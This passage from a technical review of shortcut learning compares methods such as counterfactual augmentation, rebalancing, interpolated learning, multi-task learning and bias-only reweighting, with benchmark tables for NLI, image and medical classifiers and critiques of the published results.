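The second benchmark, RM-Bench, comes closer to separating the two conditions. The better answer has the more elaborate style at the easy level, and the worse answer has it at the hard level. PRISM scored 90.6% on the easy level and 46.9% on the hard one. The closest competitor overall, a Skywork model, scored 89.0% and 46.6%, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 84.0% and 53.0%. These models had different training data, so the differences in score don't isolate the effect of the method. PRISM's reported average of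 71.0% is hard to reconcile with its scores by subject, which average 73.1%.

Ye and colleagues found almost no correlation between PRISM's scores and length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. But when style favored the worse answer, the model preferred the better one only 46.9% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A near-zero correlation across all answers doesn't rule out a shortcut that decides the close cases.

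## Do added or rebalanced examples break a shortcut?

A developer can change the training examples, rather than the loss, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In several experiments, this lowered in-distribution accuracy by a percentage point or less. Accuracy fell further when the new examples replaced ordinary data, and models often relied more on shortcuts that the developer hadn't addressed.

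Suppose a classifier has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative, and the film's genre is the cue. Of 100 positive reviews, 80 are about romances and 20 about horror films, while the 100 negative reviews have the opposite split. Resampling, masking or swapping the cue, and counterfactual editing all remove the association:

| Operation | What the developer does | Positive reviews about romances | Negative reviews about romances |
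|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Resampling | Keeps 20 reviews from each group | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Masking | Deletes all genre words | Not visible | Not visible |
| Swapping | Adds a copy of each review with the other genre and the same verdict | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Counterfactual editing | Adds a copy of each review with the same genre and the opposite verdict | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

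Balancing the data removes the most obvious reason for a model to use the cue, which is its correlation with the label, but Khani and Liang proved that balance doesn't guarantee the model will ignore the cue.

The fourth operation, mixing, blends two examples or their internal representations. Mixup, the best-known version, blends random pairs and their labels in the same proportion, so the correlation between cue and label doesn't change. Interpolated learning blends a typical example with an atypical one that has the same label. If romance counts as +1 and horror as −1, the positive reviews average 0.6. Blending each positive romance review with a positive horror review, with the horror review making up a quarter of the blend on average, lowers this to 0.2, which weakens the association but doesn't remove it.

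### Rewriting a review to reverse its verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). The workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing else. They might raise a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put sarcastic quotation marks around a word of praise. They left words like "romantic" and "horror" alone, so across the original and rewritten reviews these words appeared equally often with both labels.

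The table gives accuracy on original and then on rewritten test reviews. The linear classifier is a support vector machine that uses word frequencies.

| Training reviews | Linear classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 original + 1,700 rewritten | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% / 60.9% | 93.2% / 88.3% |
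| 19,000 original + 1,700 rewritten | 87.8% / 76.2% | 93.2% / 93.9% |

Replacing half of 3,400 original training reviews with rewritten ones lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and the linear classifier's by 1.4. Three other models gained between 1.1 and 3.7 points. Adding the rewritten reviews to 19,000 original ones did not lower any of the five models' accuracy on original reviews. So BERT and the linear classifier lost accuracy because they had fewer original reviews to train on, not because of the rewritten ones.

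Text from other sources is a fairer test than the rewritten reviews, which favour models trained on the same workers' edits. With 3,400 training reviews, models given the mixed set were more accurate than those given only original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

The loss in ordinary test accuracy was larger in natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 1,670 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, and it scored 72.2% on ordinary test pairs. Adding 6,600 edited pairs raised this to 73.5%, which was 4.3 points lower than the 77.8% from adding the same number of ordinary pairs. On test pairs with a rewritten premise, accuracy was 64.6% with the added edited pairs and 44.6% with the added ordinary pairs.

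They also weakened a known shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. A model given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on ordinary pairs after training on ordinary data and 44.0% after training on the mixture.

### Core features that nobody edits

Counterfactual edits can also teach a model to ignore core features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of two children eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". If all the edits change verbs, the word "two" appears equally often with both labels, as a spurious feature would. The model may then fail to notice when "two" becomes "three".

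Joshi and He analyse this with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed around $y$ times its mean, with a variance of 1. The squared means of the core features add up to 1, as do those of the spurious features. Editors change a subset of the core features, and the squared means of that subset add up to $a$. The unedited core features then get a weight of zero, as the spurious ones do.

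In the next table, in-distribution error is the mean squared error in predicting the label on ordinary data. Shifted error is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses only core features, on data with random spurious features.

| Training data | In-distribution error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits to all core features ($a = 1$) | 0.50 | 0 |
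| $a = 0.8$ | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| $a = 0.2$ | 0.83 | 0.33 |

With incomplete edits, the two errors are $1/(1+a)$ and $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$. Even perfect editing raises the in-distribution error here, because the model gives up an informative cue. At $a = 0.5$ the editing has no benefit on shifted data, and the in-distribution error has doubled. (Joshi and He put this break-even point at 0.77, but their own definitions give 0.5.)

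Their experiments show the same problem in real text. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. Training on edits that only insert words gave 79.3% accuracy on test edits of the same type, compared with 74.9% for training on ordinary SNLI data. But on test edits that change a negation, it gave 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary data. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit without increasing the total number of examples.

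The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so negation words predicted contradiction better than before. On MNLI pairs where a negation does not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

When all the edit types were combined, the edited data beat ordinary SNLI data on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. If writing a new example takes as long as editing an old one, crowdsourced edits are a poor use of money for this task. Results were better for film reviews, perhaps because reversing a verdict usually means changing most of the words that express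 it.

### Edits by language models

Language models make edits much cheaper. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for word pairs that predict a label. For example, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini then changed the premise so that the same hypothesis had a different label, and a panel of two models discarded any edit that either one rejected.

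Román Jaimes then fine-tuned a small classifier already trained on SNLI. Consistency here is the share of original–edited pairs in which the classifier labels both versions correctly.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| 29,262 examples, half of them edited | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus as many random SNLI examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

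Drawing a new random sample of SNLI for each pass through the data reduced the loss from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the gain in consistency.

In *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites texts more freely. It breaks a text into short statements, changes those that determine the label, and writes a new text that keeps the suspected spurious words. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data rose on all four datasets, for example from 91.5% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI.

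This suggests that varied rewrites can raise in-distribution accuracy, but some of the numbers are odd. In the other studies, BERT never scored above about 85% on MNLI, with or without mitigation. Jin and colleagues' unaugmented BERT scored 52.3% on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten film reviews, while the original study reported 82.2% after training on just 1,700 reviews. So the improvement from 52.3% to 87.2% is probably exaggerated.

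Edits can also show whether a shortcut needs mitigation. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose cues in MNLI and kept ten that reliably predicted a label. They then used language models to remove each cue from a sentence pair without changing the label, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. One cue multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model used it. Mitigating every correlation in the data would waste effort on cues like this.

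### Treating one shortcut can strengthen another

Most test beds contain one known shortcut, but real images can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background with an extra object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images. The two cues are independent within each type of car, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

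Li and colleagues measured in-distribution accuracy and how many points it dropped when one or both cues were misleading. A plus sign marks a small gain.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | +2.5 | 62.4 |
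| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Group DRO by background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO by both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Subsampling the training images by background removed the background shortcut but more than tripled the accuracy drop caused by a misleading object. The object still matched the car in about 95% of the remaining images, so it became the best easy cue. Khani and Liang's linear theory predicts the same kind of shift when a developer removes one of two cues.

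Methods that infer which examples contradict a shortcut had the same problem. JTT, for example, gives extra weight to examples that a briefly trained model misclassifies. When that model was trained for one pass through the data, it relied mainly on the background, so JTT reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. When it was trained for two passes, it relied more on the object, and the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop 5.3.

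Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. It classified a watermarked goldfish as a carton. Larger models with more training data lost less accuracy, but all of them lost some.

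Training against other ImageNet shortcuts seemed to make models rely more on watermarks. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points under standard training, and by 36 points after training with altered textures or with altered backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images, which is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

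Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains several final classifiers on one shared network. One learns from unaltered images, and each of the others learns from images with one type of cue altered. Another classifier estimates which type of alteration a test image resembles and weights the others' predictions accordingly.

On ImageNet, the method reduced the accuracy drop caused by a watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 76.39% to 76.25%. It helped less on images with altered textures, where the drop shrank from 69 to 61 points. The developer must also know every type of shortcut in advance, though not which images contain it.

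### Does interpolated learning keep in-distribution accuracy?

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use mixing when nobody has labelled the shortcut. A small model first learns the task. The examples it gets right count as typical, and those it gets wrong count as untypical. The main model then trains on untypical examples as usual but replaces the representation of each typical example with

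$$z = (1-\lambda)\, f(x_{\text{typical}}) + \lambda\, f(x_{\text{untypical}}),$$

where $f$ is the main model's encoder and both examples have the same label. A new $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 is drawn at random each time, so the typical example always contributes at least half. When Korakakis and colleagues allowed larger values, accuracy dropped sharply.

The hard test data in the next table are challenge sets for the first three tasks and groups of examples that contradict the shortcut for the other two.

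| Dataset | Ordinary test data: standard | Ordinary test data: interpolated | Hard test data: standard | Hard test data: interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9% | 84.6% | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 88.4% | 87.8% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.2% | 89.8% | 33.8% | 56.9% |
| Abusive tweets | 81.3% | 78.8% | 35.6% | 61.2% |
| CivilComments | 85.2% | 84.7% | 63.5% | 73.9% |

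According to the abstract, there is no loss of accuracy on majority examples, but according to the limitations section, in-distribution accuracy can fall. It fell on all five datasets. On four of them it fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as much as it varies between runs. The 2.5-point loss on abusive tweets is clearly real, though every other mitigation in the comparison lost at least 5 points on that dataset.

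Mixup also lost only 0.2 points on MNLI, but it reached just 69.3% on HANS, so choosing which examples to blend helps. Korakakis and colleagues report that giving 5% of the training examples wrong labels cut the MNLI accuracy of standard training from 84.9% to 41.8%. That is far more than so little noise should do, which casts some doubt on the experiments. Their method also depends on what the small model has learned, so a shortcut that the small model doesn't use may go untreated, as with JTT on UrbanCars.

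### When augmentation costs accuracy

Discarding data reduced in-distribution accuracy the most. Subsampling balances the eight groups in UrbanCars by cutting each one to the size of the smallest, which leaves 1% of the training set, and accuracy fell by 26.5 points. Last Layer Ensemble relied about as little on the two shortcut cues but lost only 0.9 points, so most of the 26.5-point drop must come from the missing images.

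One way to limit this loss is to train the network on all the data and then retrain only its final layer on balanced groups. Ravuru and Srivastava did this on CivilComments, using the cues their language model had found. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On MNLI, the same approach lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and made it no more robust. They suggest that retraining the final layer alone can't correct shortcuts based on sentence structure.

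Unnatural examples can lower in-distribution accuracy if they replace natural ones. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs with artificially altered textures scored 60.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, 16 points below the standard model. When Li and colleagues used altered textures only to retrain the final layer, accuracy fell by less than half a point.

Text edits can introduce errors too. Kaushik and colleagues describe an early program that swapped "he" and "she" but left names unchanged, so names and pronouns could end up mismatched. Language models write more fluently but still make mistakes. In an audit of 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's system had accepted as preserving the label, six had changed it, and training on such edits with the old label would teach the model wrong answers.

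Edits can also change how common each label is. A third of SNLI pairs are neutral, meaning the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. Román Jaimes turned entailments into contradictions and vice versa, and turned neutral pairs into one or the other. No edit produced a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the fine-tuning set was neutral. A classifier trained on this set may predict "neutral" too rarely on ordinary data.

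Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss to the classifier forgetting what it had learned earlier, but the change in label shares may explain part of it. Adding random SNLI examples also raised the share of neutral examples to a quarter, so the recovery in accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Kaushik and colleagues avoided the problem by starting with equal numbers of examples for each label and asking for each example to be edited towards each of the other two labels.

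## Does learning several tasks at once reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Instead of changing the examples, a developer can train the model to predict more about each one. In multi-task learning, one encoder $f$ turns every input into a representation, and each task $t$ has its own output head $h_t$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses,

$$\sum_t w_t\, L_t\big(h_t(f(x)),\, y_t\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the label for task $t$ and $w_t$ sets how much the task counts. Adding tasks has usually changed accuracy on ordinary test data by about a point in either direction. The effect on shifted data depends heavily on the choice of task.

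Suppose the bird classifier also has to predict beak shape. The background reveals little about beaks, so the encoder has to represent the bird, even if the background is enough to tell waterbirds from landbirds. This makes the core features available to the waterbird head, but it may still rely on the background. If the extra task is instead to predict the scene, the encoder has to represent the background in detail, which makes the shortcut easier to use. An unrelated task may also take up capacity that the main task needs.

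### Learning more from a few counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested multi-task learning on MNLI and on QQP, the duplicate-question dataset. Their challenge sets were HANS for MNLI and PAWS for QQP. PAWS contains pairs like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which use the same words but differ in meaning, so word overlap is misleading.

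The MNLI models were trained jointly on SNLI, QQP and PAWS, and the QQP models on MNLI, SNLI and HANS. All datasets had a weight of 1.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One task | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT | Several tasks | 83.7% | 68.2% | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa | One task | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa | Several tasks | 86.4% | 72.8% | 91.7% | 51.7% |

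Multi-task learning lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.8 and 1.0 points, more than the variation between runs, so the abstract's claim that it doesn't hurt in-distribution performance is true only for QQP. The gains on PAWS were large, but BERT still scored below chance. On HANS, only BERT improved.

Including SNLI seems to cause much of BERT's drop in MNLI accuracy. When Tu and colleagues left SNLI out, MNLI accuracy was 84.3%, almost the single-task level, and HANS accuracy was still 66.9%.

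They attribute the gains to the extra tasks helping a model learn from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. To test this, they removed 228 such counterexamples from QQP's 364,000 examples. BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the single-task result. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it by only 1.6 points, and so did removing 727 counterexamples from MNLI, an extra task. The extra tasks therefore didn't make up for the counterexamples missing from QQP.

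The HANS results fit this account. BERT gained 13.7 points on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, but less than 3 points on the other two types. About 85% of the counterexamples in MNLI are of the first type.

Pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of unlabelled text, has the same limit. A BERT model scored 62.5% on HANS with pre-training and 49.9% without it. But most pre-trained models fell to near-chance accuracy when the researchers removed the 6.4% of training examples that most clearly contradicted the shortcut. Neither method is likely to help much with a shortcut that has no exceptions in the training data.

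### Extra information as an input or an output

Developers often have additional information about each example, such as the local climate for a satellite measurement. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared giving this information to the model as an input with training the model to predict it. In the second approach, the model learned the tasks one after the other rather than jointly. It first learned to predict the extra information on many unlabelled examples, then learned the main task from a small labelled set.

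They used three datasets:

- **Faces:** The task is to predict gender in CelebA. The extra information is seven attributes, such as makeup and beards, and the shifted test set contains people wearing hats.
- **Cropland:** The task is to recognise farmland in satellite images. The extra information is location and vegetation data, and the shifted test images come from other US states.
- **Land cover:** The task is to classify terrain, such as grassland, from satellite measurements. The extra information is climate data, and the shifted test set is Africa.

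The table gives in-distribution and then shifted accuracy.

| Use of the extra information | Faces | Cropland | Land cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% / 72.6% | 94.5% / 90.3% | 75.9% / 58.3% |
| Input | 92.4% / 77.4% | 95.3% / 84.2% | 76.6% / 54.8% |
| Output | 94.0% / 77.7% | 95.1% / 91.6% | 72.5% / 61.0% |
| Both (In-N-Out) | 93.4% / 79.4% | 95.5% / 91.9% | 77.4% / 61.5% |

Using the extra information as an input raised in-distribution accuracy on all three datasets but lowered accuracy on shifted data in both satellite tasks. Location was probably the main cause of the drop for cropland. When the researchers supplied only the vegetation data as extra input, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points above the baseline, but the in-distribution gain disappeared.

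Training the model to predict the extra information as an output raised accuracy under distribution shift on every dataset. It also raised in-distribution accuracy on two of them but lowered it by 3.4 points on land cover.

Xie and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model. An input of $d$ numbers affects both the label and the extra information only through $k < d$ underlying features. Learning to predict the extra information reveals these features, so the main task has to estimate only $k$ weights instead of $d$. With $n$ labelled examples and no distribution shift, the expected error due to limited data is then proportional to $k/n$ instead of $d/n$, which is a 90% reduction if $d$ is 100 and $k$ is 10.

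In this setting, the expected error is provably never higher than the baseline's on any test distribution, including ordinary test data. The drop in accuracy on land cover therefore means that the real data violated one of the proof's assumptions. The satellite measurements may contain signs of land cover that don't help predict climate, and the encoder may have discarded them.

Some of the gain on shifted data came from the unlabelled examples rather than the extra task. In a smaller land-cover experiment, pre-training on unlabelled data from outside Africa gave 57.7% accuracy in Africa, no better than the baseline. Adding unlabelled African data raised this to 59.8%.

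In-N-Out uses the extra information both as an input and as a prediction target. A model with the extra inputs labels the unlabelled in-distribution examples, and a second model, which has already learned to predict the extra information, then trains on those labels too. Khani and Liang, two of the paper's co-authors, used similar self-training to recover accuracy after removing a cue. In In-N-Out, self-training more than recovered the accuracy lost on land cover. These experiments used only 1% to 10% of the available labels, so the benefit may be smaller when labels are plentiful.

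### Reconstructing or locating the input

A second task doesn't always need extra labels. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, trained models to fill in hidden words or image patches from the same training examples. Their argument starts with a feature that the model must reconstruct from a noisy copy. If the feature has a mean square of $v$ and the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the best weight on the noisy copy is

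$$\frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

Reconstruction gives more weight to features with more variation. In the simulated data, the core feature has $v = 1.6$ and the spurious one has $v = 1.1$, so with $\sigma^2 = 1$ the weights are 0.62 and 0.52. The core feature varies more because it is noisier, so reconstruction favours it even though the main task favours the less noisy spurious feature.

Adding image reconstruction as a training task reduces reliance on a shortcut only if the spurious feature varies less than the feature the model should use. The background of a photograph can fill most of the image, so reconstruction may require the encoder to represent the background in detail.

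The model's capacity also has to be limited, or it can represent both features and still use the shortcut. In the simulation, adding reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 94.0% when the limit on the shared weights was tight, but lowered it from 48.3% to zero when the limit was loose.

For real data, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty on the shared representation. The results, as average and then worst-group accuracy, were:

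| Training | Waterbirds | CivilComments (5% sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% / 85.4% | 81.4% / 67.4% |
| L1 penalty | 94.7% / 86.4% | 80.3% / 66.3% |
| Reconstruction | 95.0% / 85.3% | 80.3% / 68.5% |
| Both | 95.4% / 87.5% | 82.0% / 69.4% |

The combination raised average accuracy on both datasets, with no sign of a trade-off. But the worst-group gains were about two points, similar to the variation between runs. On the full MNLI dataset, the method reached 69.7% in the worst group, well below group DRO's 78.0%. It also needs a pre-trained model. Without pre-training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 12.0%, compared with 10.1% for standard training and 49.9% for JTT.

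Training on a more detailed version of the main task can also make a shortcut less useful. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, trained models to detect a collapsed lung. On their robustness test, models trained on yes-or-no labels had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained to draw a box around the problem reached 0.72, and those trained to trace its outline reached 0.82. A cue elsewhere in the image may reveal that a lung has collapsed, but it is much less useful for drawing the outline.

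### When one task's features become another's shortcut

Joint training can spread spurious features between tasks. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects cows and also recognises scenes. The shared encoder has to represent pastures for the scene task. If most cows in the training data stand in pastures, the cow detector can use those features too.

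One theorem shows that when two tasks have separate core features but correlated labels, the best classifier for one task also uses the other task's features. Even if the labels are uncorrelated, a model trained on limited data gives those features some weight by chance. *Exploring Transferability of Self-Supervised Learning by Task Conflict Calibration* (2025) has a similar theorem for self-supervised learning, where the training tasks come from the data itself.

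The proof applies to any classifier with access to both sets of features, including one trained only to detect cows, so it doesn't show that joint training makes the problem worse. Stronger evidence comes from experiments on two synthetic datasets in which the correlation between the labels changes at test time. Multi-SEM contains simulated numerical features, and Multi-MNIST contains images with two digits. The last column shows how much of the model's sensitivity to its input came from the other task's features.

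| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Sensitivity to the other task's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM | One task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Multi-SEM | Both tasks | 93.6% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| Multi-MNIST | One task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26.1% |
| Multi-MNIST | Both tasks | 98.7% | 84.6% | 32.8% |

The jointly trained models fitted the training data slightly better, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain their lower test accuracy. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) also found that harmful transfer between tasks starts early in training and appears as worse generalisation at a similar training loss. Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy on new data with the original correlation, so the effect of joint training on in-distribution accuracy is unknown.

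Hu and colleagues also compared joint and single-task training on real data. On three image benchmarks with some shift between training and test data, single-task models performed 2.4% to 12.2% worse in relative terms than jointly trained ones. On film ratings, single-task models did only 0.2% better. The jointly trained film model had still learned a spurious feature. To predict ratings of children's films, it used a module that responded to title words such as "strip" and "die", and this module made predictions worse on validation data.

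One remedy splits the encoder into modules, penalises correlations between them, and uses a variant of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find the modules that help each task in both the training and validation data. It outperformed plain joint training by a relative 5.5% on average.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test multi-task learning against shortcuts directly. The closest is the medical benchmark by Müller and Berens, whose standard-training baseline is a two-task model. On chest X-rays, the model predicts effusion from one half of its representation and the patient's sex from the other half. Despite this separation, it still used sex as a shortcut. Müller and Berens didn't train a model on effusion alone, so their results don't show whether the second task helped or hurt.

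### Using a second task to test for a shortcut

A model may encode a cue without relying on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a test that varies how strongly the model encodes the cue. In their main example, a model detects effusion in chest X-rays while a second head predicts the patient's age. A positive weight on the second head's gradient makes the encoder represent age more strongly, while a negative weight suppresses age, as in domain-adversarial training. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 weights.

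Brown and colleagues froze each model's encoder and trained a linear predictor on its output to measure how much the model encoded age. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, while guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. They also measured unfairness, meaning how much the true and false positive rates changed with age. Since age can be a genuine risk factor, they count its use as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

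The researchers repeated the test after removing some patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. In the table, a negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer.

| Data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.882 |
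| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |

On the biased data, suppressing age roughly halved the unfairness and slightly lowered AUC. Balancing the data made the models fairer without lowering AUC.

How strongly a model encoded age was a poor predictor of its fairness. Among models with an age error of about 9 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age on the balanced data and by 47% on the biased data. Yang and colleagues later found that disease classifiers for X-rays, retinal scans and skin images encode demographic attributes, but encoding an attribute doesn't by itself show that a classifier uses it as a shortcut.

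Brown and colleagues also tested versions of a model that detects an enlarged heart. The versions that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some of the fairer ones were as accurate as the original.

A skin-disease model gave a less clear result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The model encoded age strongly and was less sensitive to acne in older people. But the correlation between age error and unfairness (−0.18) was not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. This is weak evidence, because the correlation is nearly as large as the −0.22 that they treated as a sign of shortcut learning in the original X-ray data.

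## What does down-weighting shortcut examples cost on ordinary test data?

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, extra tasks helped a model learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. A more direct way to give those few more influence is to down-weight the many examples that the shortcut already solves. Several methods use a deliberately weak bias-only model to identify the examples to down-weight. With BERT as the main model, the drop in accuracy on ordinary test data has ranged from zero to about four points. The drop is larger for some kinds of example, and no method has avoided it when a shortcut solves most of the training set.

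### Building the bias-only model

The usual way to build a bias-only model is to restrict its input. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) gave a linear classifier five measures of word overlap between premise and hypothesis, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. These measures don't capture who did what to whom, so any pair the classifier gets right can be solved from overlap alone. Another common choice for MNLI is a model that uses only the hypothesis. For questions about images, Clark and colleagues' model received only the type of question, such as "How many".

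The bias-only model assigns a probability to each label of each training example. The main model then trains on the same examples with a loss that depends on these probabilities. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

### Four training objectives

Let $p_k$ be the main model's probability for label $k$, $b_k$ the bias-only model's, and $c$ the correct label. Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

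$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat p_c.$$

When the bias-only model already favours the correct label, the product does too, so learning from the example can reduce the loss only a little. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, $b$ cancels out and the loss is the ordinary one. Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule, which makes it the right way to combine the two sources of evidence if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label and all labels are equally common.

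That independence often fails, so Clark and colleagues also proposed learned-mixin, which lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each input:

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\, b_k^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the main model's representation of the input and $w$ is a learned list of weights. With $g = 1$ this is product of experts. With $g = 0$ the bias-only model has no effect, and the main model can learn the shortcut as usual. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that grows as $b^{g}$ becomes more even across the labels. They tuned the penalty on the challenge sets themselves, because they had no suitable validation data, so their results for this version are probably optimistic.

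Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed debiased focal loss, which weights each example directly:

$$\text{loss} = -(1 - b_c)^{\gamma} \log p_c.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives standard training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives simple reweighting. At the default of $\gamma = 2$, an example that the bias-only model solves with 80% confidence keeps 4% of its weight.

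Confidence regularisation changes the target instead of the weight. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train a teacher, a copy of the main model, in the standard way. They flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ according to how easily the bias-only model solves the example, and train the main model to match the result:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_c}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_c}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k.$$

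The target is almost the same as the teacher's probabilities when $b_c$ is close to 0, and almost uniform across labels when $b_c$ is close to 1.

All of these objectives act on the model's output. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov found that such training can make the cue easier to extract from the model's representation.

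### One example under each objective

For example, a sentence pair might have complete word overlap and a correct label of entailment. The bias-only model might give entailment a probability of 80% and the other two labels 10% each, while the teacher gives entailment 90% and the others 5% each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label a probability of one third.

Under product of experts, the combined probabilities are then 80%, 10% and 10%. Training raises the main model's raw score for entailment in proportion to the gap between the combined probability of entailment and 1, which is $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$. In standard training, the gap would be $1 - 0.33 = 0.67$.

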